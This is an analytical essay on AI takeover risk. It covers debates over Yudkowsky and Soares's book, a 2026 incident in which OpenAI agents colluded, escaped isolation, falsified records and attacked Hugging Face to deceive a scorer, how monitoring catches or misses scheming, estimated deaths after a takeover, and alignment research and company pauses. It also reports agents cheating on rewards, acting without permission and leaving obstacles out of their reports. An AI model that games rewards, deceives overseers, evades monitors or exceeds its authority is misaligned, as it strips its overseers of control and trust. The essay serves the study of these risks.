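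Critics of the book mostly accept that nobody can fully rehearse the last test, but they dispute how likely today's methods are to fail it. One participant in the LessWrong discussion remarked that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so new conditions may not differ in any way that matters. Another, an alignment researcher, objected that there would be many successive models, each more capable than the last and given more responsible work. For disaster to come without warning, a model would have to acquire misaligned aims, act on none of them, identify with its successors and wait several generations for its chance. It would also have to hide all this perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher thought it far more likely that people would see increasingly large failures, and that if they lost, it would be after "many shots".

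The replies to the researcher accepted that there would be warnings but doubted they would be enough. If developers caught and corrected a scheming model ten times, the next model might be honest, or it might scheme in a way their monitoring misses. They would find out which only when the model could really take over. This holds even if capability rises smoothly, because people would still have to use lessons from failures they survived to prevent one they wouldn't survive.

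Kraus sees no good reason to expect a sharp break between AI that people can safely study and AI past the point of no return. Without such a break, each generation of AI could keep helping to align the next. A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED* thought that, without a radical discontinuity, MIRI's case was plausible, but couldn't see how it could be certain. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* similarly finds takeover plausible but rejects any claim that it is more than 98% likely.

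These critics seem right to question the certainty. The gap between Before and After means people can't repeat the test, but it doesn't determine their chance of passing. To put the chance of failure near 100%, Yudkowsky and Soares also need near certainty that present methods produce aims nobody intended and that an AI will act on those aims once it can. Giving up that certainty brings little comfort, though. As *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out, anyone who can't be more than 90% confident that every step of the optimistic plan will work is accepting at least a 10% risk of ruin.

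### Karnofsky's premises in 2026

The most capable models of early 2023 had gone through a lot of pretraining and, as Karnofsky put it in his essay, "tiny amounts of reinforcement learning". He thought the shortest route from those models to very powerful AI was fairly favourable, but guessed that training would come to depend more on rewarding outcomes.

That guess has held up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes extensive reinforcement learning on agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running code and using other software. The scoring was sometimes badly wrong. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without access to the original. It got hold of the original anyway, copied it and earned a high reward, which reinforced the behaviour. When OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the July incident, it found that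 this kind of cheating had become more frequent as training went on. The company now says it is extending its use of scoring that considers how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did.

The evidence on ambitious goals is more encouraging. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and their risks, found in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to look as if they had finished. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. METR also found that the most advanced models still did their hard reasoning in ordinary language, where people and other AI systems can read it, which is something Karnofsky hadn't counted on.

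### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, came a month later. OpenAI was testing whether its agents could exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files that they exchanged in less than a week.

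Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct string for any task. They also inferred from a published description of the test that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the string. They spent much of their later work looking for ways to deceive the scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

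OpenAI and METR explain the motive differently. OpenAI's technical report mainly describes agents looking for solutions online, whereas METR concluded that understanding the scorer was a stronger motive than stealing answers. METR's explanation fits better, because some agents kept attacking for days after they had the right string.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. Agents first left messages for each other in May, and late that month an internal team noticed some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the test, but they decided they didn't need to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI removed the agents' unauthorised access and wiped their message board without realising its significance. The tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later the agents had a new board and were back on the internet. The worst of the intrusion took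 place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. OpenAI connected the breach with its own agents on 20 July.

OpenAI had better safeguards than the ones it used in these tests. It uses AI to monitor the written reasoning of many of its models, but it hadn't applied those monitors here. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had by then improved the monitors knowing what the agents had done. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT made attempts to compromise infrastructure over 100 times rarer.

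OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. Although that combination may well have been rare, the individual factors weren't. OpenAI itself says that all current frontier models sometimes cheat to earn rewards. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Anthropic has disclosed similar escapes and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major companies.

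### How much of this was luck

The incident supports the alignment researcher's prediction that failures would be visible and would grow before they became fatal. The agents wrote down what they were doing in readable text. Some refused to take part, and others objected to particular tactics. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training, among other measures. But the incident also supports the worry that people will see a failure and carry on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes the same criticism.

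The main piece of luck was probably that the agents were trying to deceive a machine. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified records of what an agent had done. These were small, obvious attempts to fool the scorer, but the same technique could mislead a human reader. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

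*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) is less reassuring. Cotra, who investigated the incident with Greenblatt, thinks the agents could easily have hidden their activity from people if they had tried. Cotra felt that the incident was more than halfway from the typical cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Cotra expects that within another six months frontier agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, and that the next warning may not be as clear. "More than halfway" is one investigator's impression and isn't based on a defined scale, and a hidden operation would still be several steps short of controlling the world.

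The incident also weakens Karnofsky's hope that large numbers of aligned systems could keep a few misaligned ones in check. In July, hundreds of agents running mostly on one model took up the same forbidden project, even though OpenAI had given them separate tasks and tried to keep them apart. More copies of a model don't help much if they all tend to go wrong in the same circumstances.

His AI watchdogs had mixed results too. METR had so much material to read that it relied heavily on AI, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. In one case, an AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. A second AI analyst, asked to check, replied that the first might have overstated the problem. METR found no sign that either had done this on purpose.

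### Telling a lucky world from a doomed one

A frightening but survivable incident could happen in either kind of world, so what happens after developers correct a fault would be more useful evidence. If alignment methods work on the causes of misbehaviour, training against one kind of cheating should also reduce kinds that nobody trained against, and keep doing so in more capable models. If the methods only suppress whatever developers look for, each new model will cheat in another way. The agents' quick return to the internet in July looks like the second pattern, but it is weak evidence because OpenAI had repaired its infrastructure but hadn't yet retrained the model.

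One participant in the LessWrong discussion proposed a stricter test, under which no one should build more capable models until existing ones almost never fail at alignment-related tasks within their abilities. Another warned that a falling failure rate can look like progress even if the dangerous case has not been addressed.

It would also help to know why the agents behaved as they did. METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the motives behind the worst of them, including how training produced those motives. Its own inquiry couldn't go that far, because it dealt almost entirely with 7–13 July and the investigators had no access to the model responsible for most of the activity. Readers in the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* complained that the investigators had not been allowed to examine how the behaviour arose or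 whether it belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI did invite the investigators back twice and gave them more data each time.

A long stretch without incidents could mean that models are behaving well, or that they have become better at hiding misbehaviour. How reassuring this is depends on the monitoring. If monitors have a 90% chance of catching a scheming model within a year, a year without incidents is ten times as likely with an honest model as with a scheming one. If the chance is only 20%, such a year is just 1.25 times as likely with an honest model, and hardly counts as evidence. METR found in June that real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality, and that agents could disable or fool them. Companies could measure the catch rate by planting misbehaviour and seeing how much their monitors find, though misbehaviour subtler than the planted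 examples might still get through.

Survival so far is weaker evidence still. Karnofsky uses nuclear weapons as an example. Even if the risk of a nuclear detonation outside tests had been 1% in every year since 1945, there would have been about a 44% chance of getting to 2026 without one, so we can't tell from the record whether the yearly risk was serious or very small. Survival is even weaker evidence about AI. If no AI system has yet been capable of taking over, people would have survived until now whether alignment was going well or badly, so survival alone gives no reason to think either more likely than before.

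## What people could keep after an AI takeover

If people lose control to misaligned AI, what happens to them depends on the AI systems' goals and on how the takeover goes. The AI systems could kill everyone, or kill billions of people and leave survivors. They could let nearly everyone live comfortably while making every important decision and keeping almost all the resources of space. They could also agree to a settlement in which people keep some power, such as control of a territory or a right to a fixed share of what the AI systems produce. Even a future without humans would have some value if the AI systems had lives worth living or pursued worthwhile projects, as they might.

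How much these differences matter depends on what a person cares about. Someone who mainly wants their children to grow up would see an enormous gap between extinction and comfortable survival without control, while someone who thinks value rises in proportion to resources would see hardly any. On that second view, if people keep a billionth of the reachable universe, then L, the value left after failure in the earlier formula, is about a billionth of the best possible. But if value has a ceiling, a few billion contented people on a well-kept Earth might be worth a large fraction of the best possible future.

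### Greenblatt's estimates

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI takes over, about 50% of living people would die on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. The average covers outcomes ranging from almost nobody dying to everyone dying. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

His definitions affect the numbers. He counts a takeover only if AI systems seize effectively all power, and excludes cases where they buy it from people and largely honor the deal. His figures therefore don't cover most negotiated settlements. He counts people as dead if an AI, without their informed consent, alters their minds so drastically that they become someone very different. People who agree to have their brains scanned and run on a computer count as alive.

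Greenblatt accepts that if AI systems had all the power and no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die. The most likely cause would be industry growing so fast that it boils the oceans or uses up the planet for materials. But he thinks keeping people alive would probably delay this expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. That delay would reduce the resources the AI systems could eventually reach by well under a billionth. Keeping people only as scanned brains might take about a trillionth of those resources.

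An AI would therefore need only a very slight preference for human survival to spare people, and Greenblatt puts the chance that it would have one at perhaps 85%. It might care a little about people for their own sake, or others, such as aliens it later meets, might reward it for keeping them alive. He also mentions acausal trade, in which parties that can never communicate cooperate by predicting each other's choices. People in a world that had solved alignment could simulate AI systems that believe they have just taken over, and reward those that spare their humans. An AI unsure whether it was in such a simulation would then have a reason to spare people.

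An AI that cared slightly about people might still not protect them. An impatient AI could strongly object to even a month's delay, although it would also gain less from a takeover and be more willing to accept a deal. If several AI systems were racing for resources, any that slowed down to protect people might lose much of its share. An AI might also never get round to protecting people, since human organisations rarely attend to tiny, easy tasks unrelated to their main work. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 20% chance that obstacles like these would stop an AI from acting on a slight preference. He puts the chance that the preference exists at 85%, so the chance that it exists and is enough is about 70% (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). He then adjusts the odds slightly in people's favour, mainly because he sees perhaps a 30% chance that the AI cares a good deal more.

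People could also die in the takeover itself. Killing much of the population might make a takeover easier, particularly for weaker AI systems that are less sure of winning, and failed attempts could kill many people too. But AI systems might want to keep human allies for a while. Greenblatt also considers it possible, though unlikely, that AI systems would actively want to kill people or alter them drastically because people featured so prominently in their training.

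| Cause of death | Chance that it causes extinction | Greenblatt's guess about deaths more broadly |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die; about 30% of people die on average |
| A wish to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

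The extinction figures add up to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die from all causes combined. This adds another 26 percentage points, bringing the expected share of people who die to about half.

The 85% figure matters most in this calculation and has the least support. Greenblatt lists reasons why an AI might slightly prefer that humans survive, but says he ran out of time to discuss them in detail.

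### Why cheapness is not enough

Keeping people alive would take an AI few resources, but that alone is no reason to expect it to do so. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), made this point against people who said that AI would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He imagined a superintelligence building a shell around the Sun to capture its light. Leaving a hole big enough to keep the Earth lit would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that light. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, and Arnault doesn't send strangers that amount just because he could easily afford to.

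Some people reply that AI systems would trade with humans, since trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, the country of Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. To have 30 of each, Freedonia must work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45 hours. But this calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist, and it doesn't show that Freedonia gains more by trading than by taking Sylvania's land. When cars replaced horses, people sent many horses to glue factories because the animals' work was no longer worth the price of their hay.

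Soares (2023) added in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who had built one superintelligence might build another. An indifferent AI would probably find it easier to kill them than to guard against a rival. One commenter replied that even several AI guards for every human would use far less than a trillionth of the available resources. That would reassure people only if the AI had some reason to provide the guards.

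Greenblatt doesn't rely only on the claim that sparing people would take few of an AI's resources. The objections above are a good answer to anyone who does. He and Yudkowsky agree that a completely indifferent AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky wrote that his comparison with Arnault refuted only the argument from the size of the solar system, and that whether an AI would care about people was a separate question.

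### How likely slight concern is, and what it would lead to

In a reply to Soares, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people at about 50%. He thought the most likely cause was war between AI systems, because moving a few days faster could win one of them a much larger share of resources. He thought it possible but less likely that AI systems would kill people out of complete indifference. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano expected AI systems to have similarly messy preferences. He could imagine lowering his estimate of the chance that they would care a little about people to 50%, but not to 10%.

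Soares thinks that making an AI care about humans even a tiny amount, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He and Yudkowsky develop this argument in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suspect that caring about almost anything one comes across is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and a tribal past. If so, an AI could learn everything about human concerns from its training text without sharing any of them.

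A reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance of slight concern at no more than 10–15%. This included 1% for preferences acquired in training, 1% for trade with worlds where people had solved alignment, and 5–10% for dealings with aliens. Most of the disagreement over survival is about how likely slight concern is, since replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 12% lowers the chance that it exists and is enough from about 70% to about 10%.

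There is no direct evidence for that number. Today's models usually treat people considerately, but like Bob's conduct as mock dictator, this is weak evidence of what they would do with real power. A takeover would also be evidence that training had gone wrong. The training might have failed to make the AI accept human control but still left it with some concern for people, or it might have failed at both. People can reasonably judge which is more likely, but they have no way to check a precise probability.

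The two sides also disagree about what an AI's slight concern for humans would lead to. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI with millions or billions of preferences, including one for "free people getting what they want". The AI spends a billionth of the universe on that preference. They doubt that this would go well, because an AI's preferences affect one another. They think an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them first, just as people who love nature might want to get rid of parasites that eat their hosts alive.

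An AI could also interpret the preference in many ways. It might grant every wish within a fixed budget, including the first wish that everyone be destroyed. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples of what could go wrong, not as predictions. They think people would flourish only if an AI cared about them in exactly the right way, and that few kinds of slight concern would qualify.

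These examples are persuasive evidence that an AI's slight concern for people would not guarantee them a good life. They are much weaker evidence for extinction, because many of them leave people alive in confined or unpleasant circumstances. People disagree partly because they classify such outcomes differently. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans, but if it replaced people with an improved copy of humanity, he would say it had killed them. Greenblatt also counts drastic changes made without consent as death, but under his definition, people whom an AI kept forever under the values of the 2020s would be survivors.

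Despite the title of his book, Soares doesn't claim to know that people would have no future after an AI takeover. He mentions possibilities such as a spare asteroid turned into a computer, or an alien zoo, but has thought little about them because he considers them minor compared with losing the rest of the universe. A commenter objected that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about distant galaxies, so telling them that death is almost certain would mislead them if it isn't true. Soares denied that his wording was misleading, saying that every plausible future he could see for humanity after such a takeover went through something he would call death.

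Greenblatt and Christiano both think the exact death toll should have little effect on how hard people try to prevent a takeover. That seems right when the only choice is whether to prevent one. The death toll matters more to someone weighing a takeover against another danger, such as a nuclear war or a permanent human dictatorship.

### Whether rule by misaligned AI could be good

Some writers think a future run by misaligned AI could be good even if it contained no people.

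In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Barnett argues that a total utilitarian, who wants the universe to contain as much wellbeing as possible no matter whose it is, has no clear reason to prefer aligned AI. AI systems with strange goals could be conscious and enjoy achieving them, much as people enjoy owning luxury watches. Consciousness may not be especially rare, since octopuses and humans are probably both conscious even though their last common ancestor was a very primitive flatworm. AI systems that learned from human writing would probably also share many human ideas about what is valuable.

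Barnett thinks aligned AI would be less useful to a utilitarian than many people assume. Few people want to fill space with happy beings, and most would use aligned AI to make themselves richer and more comfortable. Conscious AI would then exist only where it was an efficient way to produce goods, which could also happen under misaligned AI. Barnett concludes that alignment work may be roughly neutral for a total utilitarian. He thinks it is much more clearly beneficial to people alive today and to anyone who values the survival of the human species for its own sake.

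The main objection is that by-products are probably a poor source of value. If people who deliberately create good lives controlled 1% of resources, and produced a hundred times as much value per unit as industry does by accident, their 1% would be worth slightly more than the other 99%. A civilisation that included even a few such people would be far better than one without them. Barnett could reply that some AI systems might also aim to create good lives. The objection therefore depends on whether people are more likely than AI systems to have this aim, and on whether the best uses of resources are so much better than ordinary ones, which remains unsettled. A civilisation that doesn't care about wellbeing could also create enormous suffering, for example if pain were an efficient way to control its workers.

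In 2018, Christiano asked which AI systems would make good successors to humanity. He didn't expect them to be good by default. In a passage Barnett quotes, he compares AI to the children people raise and also to the companies they create, and imagines an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through space and pursuing its equivalent of profit.

Christiano also proposed a thought experiment, summarised in *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* (2023). People would simulate the evolution of another civilisation until it was slightly less advanced than their own, then hand it control of the real world if it proved to be "nice", meaning that it would give strangers the same chance rather than risk extinction. If many civilisations followed this rule, those that failed in their own world might get a future in someone else's. Nobody can run such a simulation, and Christiano still preferred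 aligned AI because it would give people more time to think before doing anything irreversible. He saw a good but unaligned successor as a fallback.

Aligned AI doesn't guarantee a good future either, because one person could use obedient AI systems to seize power. Anybody willing to do that would probably be unusually ruthless, and might also be vengeful or cruel. Developers train their models to be honest and considerate, so rule by AI could conceivably turn out better than rule by such a person. But people know roughly what human rulers want, and have very little idea what an AI that had escaped its makers' control would want. As training comes to depend more on automated tasks, the drives it produces may have more to do with finishing work than with treating people well. Human coups are therefore worth guarding against too, but the comparison is only a weak reason to worry less about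 an AI takeover.

### Making failure less bad

If misaligned AI systems could differ so much in what they would do with power, people might be able to influence which kind they get. Lukas Gloor, who works on preventing extreme suffering in the future, argued in 2016 for trying to do this through "fail-safe" measures. He pointed out that even among futures where uncontrolled AI destroys humanity, some could contain vastly more suffering than others. Avoiding the worst futures might be much easier than getting everything right.

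Developers could avoid designs in which a small mistake turns a nearly correct goal into a terrible one. For example, if an AI rates outcomes by how happy people are, a single reversed sign would make it pursue misery. Developers could also give an AI a surrogate goal, such as a strong dislike of something harmless like the destruction of a particular metal sphere. The hope is that anyone trying to extort the AI would then threaten the sphere instead of threatening to torture people.

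In 2024 Lukas Finnveden proposed a broader set of backup plans. He suggested studying which traits people would want a misaligned AI to have, and whether training could produce them. Such an AI might be less spiteful, for example, or more willing to cooperate.

If Soares is right that giving an AI lasting concern for people is almost as hard as aligning it completely, a backup plan that depends on such concern will probably fail along with the main plan. Preventing spite may be easier, because an AI can have no wish to hurt people without valuing them. Researchers can already test whether a change in training makes a model less vindictive, but not whether the change would last in a far more capable AI that no longer answered to anyone.

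Some measures could help regardless of the AI's goals. Greenblatt notes that efforts that don't prevent an eventual takeover could still reduce deaths along the way. He gives the example of an AI system killing large numbers of people with a pandemic while trying to gain power. Better vaccines and protective equipment could then save many lives, and they would be useful against natural diseases even if no AI ever tried to take over.

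People could also try to negotiate. Fighting uses up resources, so an AI that could defeat humanity might still prefer a settlement. But it would have no selfish reason to give people more than it would lose by fighting them, which could be very little. Even at the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, everyone alive would need roughly 4% of the world's land. That is a negligible share of the universe, but it would be a noticeable share of an AI's resources while the AI was still confined to the Earth, and releasing a pathogen might use up much less. The AI would also grow stronger after signing, so people would need some way to make it keep its promises once it no longer feared them.

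It may be easier to reach an agreement before an AI is confident of winning. A company could promise a model future resources in return for admitting that its aims differ from the ones its developers intended, or for working honestly on aligning later models. Suppose the model thinks it has a 10% chance of seizing the whole universe and would get nothing if it tried and failed. If it values resources in proportion to their quantity, it will refuse any offer of less than a tenth of the universe. But if it would be almost as happy with a single star system as with the whole universe, a believable promise of one is far better for it than a 10% chance of everything. Such offers are therefore most likely to work on AIs with modest aims.

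The promise has to be believable, though. Developers routinely test their models with invented scenarios, so a model could easily mistake a real offer for another test. A company would probably need a record of keeping small promises to models that pose little danger before a more dangerous model had any reason to trust it.

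## Checking whether safety work has changed anything so far

Promises to AI systems and other backup plans are too new to judge by their results, but people have worked on alignment for more than twenty years. Anyone deciding whether to join them will want to know what they have achieved.

For each piece of work, we can ask what people did, what changed afterwards, and what would probably have happened without them. The last question is the hardest to answer. If a company stops a training run because its safety team raised the alarm, but its lawyers would have stopped it a day later, the team's counterfactual effect is that the run stopped one day earlier.

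Nobody can apply this test to the probability of catastrophe itself, because there is only one world, and a catastrophe will either happen in it or not. Suppose ten years of research cut the probability from 10% to 9%. By the usual standards of statistics (an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm), an observer would need about 13,500 worlds with the research and as many without it. People can observe only intermediate effects, such as a model that lies less often or a company that delays a release. Two people who agree about all of those effects can still disagree about how much those effects reduce the risk.

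### Training models to stop misbehaving

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Scheming, which means secretly pursuing misaligned goals, is hard to catch when done well, so the researchers measured covert actions instead, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a written set of principles against covert action before acting. In more than 180 test environments unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

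The researchers compared each model with itself before the training, so the counterfactual is unusually clear. It is less clear what the training changed, because the models' written reasoning often showed that they had recognised an alignment test. When the researchers manipulated this awareness, the models behaved better if they thought they were being tested and worse if they didn't, so the researchers couldn't rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement. They also didn't study the most worrying case, a model that already has misaligned goals and hides them from its trainers.

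This problem has since become more serious. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading.

### Handing the research to AI

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere began to ask whether AI agents could do this kind of work. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that made models less prone to political bias and to sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported a larger experiment on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. For each failure, five agents running on Claude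 Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. They had up to 48 hours, with about 30 minutes of training on one chip per attempt. They could see their scores but not the test questions, and the rules forbade them to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

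(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from being honest 60% of the time to 90% has closed 75% of the gap to complete honesty. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of three to five benchmarks for each failure, so a method that left even one of them unimproved scored zero for that failure.

The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, their top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark they had never seen, and the gains held up on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is some evidence that the methods did more than suppress particular test answers, but it is limited because the unseen benchmarks still measured the same failures, such as deception.

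The researchers also recruited 28people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, in an average of 6.4 hours. However, the humans got only one attempt each, whereas the agents tried roughly 150 methods and kept the best, which favours lucky scores. The size of the agents' lead also depends on the comparison. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average for six researchers, and the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

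### What this does to the value of a human researcher

A researcher now adds less by developing one more training method for a well-measured failure. Five agents running for the full 48 hours cost about $960, at about $4 an hour each, not counting the chips that train the models. A single researcher's eight hours cost $1,200, at $150 an hour. Human guidance didn't seem to help the agents. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well.

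Other work has probably become more valuable, because agents can only improve a score that someone has defined. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark, the gains didn't carry over to other tests, so people had to find several good tests for each failure. Some dangerous failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too mild in weaker models for anyone to measure. People who can find such failures and turn them into tests would give the agents something to work on.

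Someone also has to check the agents for cheating. A monitor found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in a few it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and one that tried harder might manipulate the evaluation itself.

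There may be enough of this work for both agents and people. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), an earlier study in which agents also outperformed people, said that the field had far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. If so, the agents would mostly free people for harder problems.

It is unclear how much these results matter for catastrophe. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. MIRI would object more broadly, since it wrote in its January 2024 strategy update that the field mostly works on topics unrelated to the core difficulties of aligning AI smarter than people, or assumes those difficulties away. Neither experiment refutes this, because the models were not smarter than the people checking them.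 But the experiments do show that people can change how a model behaves in a measurable and fairly general way.

### OpenAI's two pauses

Company decisions are harder to attribute to safety work than experiments are, but they affect systems that people use. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this followed the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyberattack ability in OpenAI's safety rules. The company held back its largest planned training run for longer. It used the time to isolate its training environments better and to monitor far more of what its models did with tools. The monitoring increases the computing needed for the activity it covers by an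 estimated 20%, and OpenAI said the new security standards had significantly delayed its research.

The next incident gives a rough idea of what this achieved. On 20 September, an agent in training got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. In July, OpenAI had taken a week after the worst of the intrusion to connect it with its own agents. The August changes are the obvious explanation for the faster response, although the September incident was much smaller and staff were presumably more alert by then. OpenAI was still slower than its new rule required, because staff are supposed to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert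 is a false alarm.

OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it has fixed. METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. In late October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

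Earlier safety work probably contributed to OpenAI's decision to pause. The company would surely have repaired its systems anyway, because its agents had broken into another company, but a company can make repairs without halting its most valuable work. OpenAI's staff had defined a critical level of danger before any model came near it, so nobody had to come up with a reason to stop in the middle of a race. People outside the company can't tell how much this mattered compared with the fear of lawsuits and bad publicity.

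### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI made the decision because the model sometimes acted without the user's permission and wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done. Mint adds that OpenAI faced a trade-off between making the model persist with difficult tasks and keeping it within its authority.

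Safety work affected the outcome fairly directly in this case. Staff tested the model's alignment, the model did badly, and customers didn't get it. Without those tests, customers would probably have had the model within weeks. Some credit belongs to ordinary quality control, though, since few businesses want to pay for an assistant that misreports its own work.

The delay was also brief. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as its most capable model for complex professional work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. That is uncomfortably close to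 one of the faults that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 rather than GPT-6.1, it doesn't show how much OpenAI had repaired in those seven weeks.

| Model | Compared with | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI found it more likely to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI counted about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks |
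| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | The UK AI Security Institute found it more likely to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, as Mint reports |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Similar on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, more likely to omit known obstacles, and with more signs of recognising tests, as thezvi quotes the company |

These comparisons don't show steady progress, and the two findings about GPT-6 Astra point in opposite directions. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) gives the institute's figures as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off. A more capable model finishes more of the attacks it starts, so part of that rise may reflect skill rather than willingness. The zvi post argues that even unchanged scores are bad news, because tests become more misleading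 as models learn to recognise them, while aligning the models gets harder. That is a fair reason to distrust unchanged scores, but it doesn't show whether the models' real behaviour has improved or worsened.

### The employees' letter and the lost pledge

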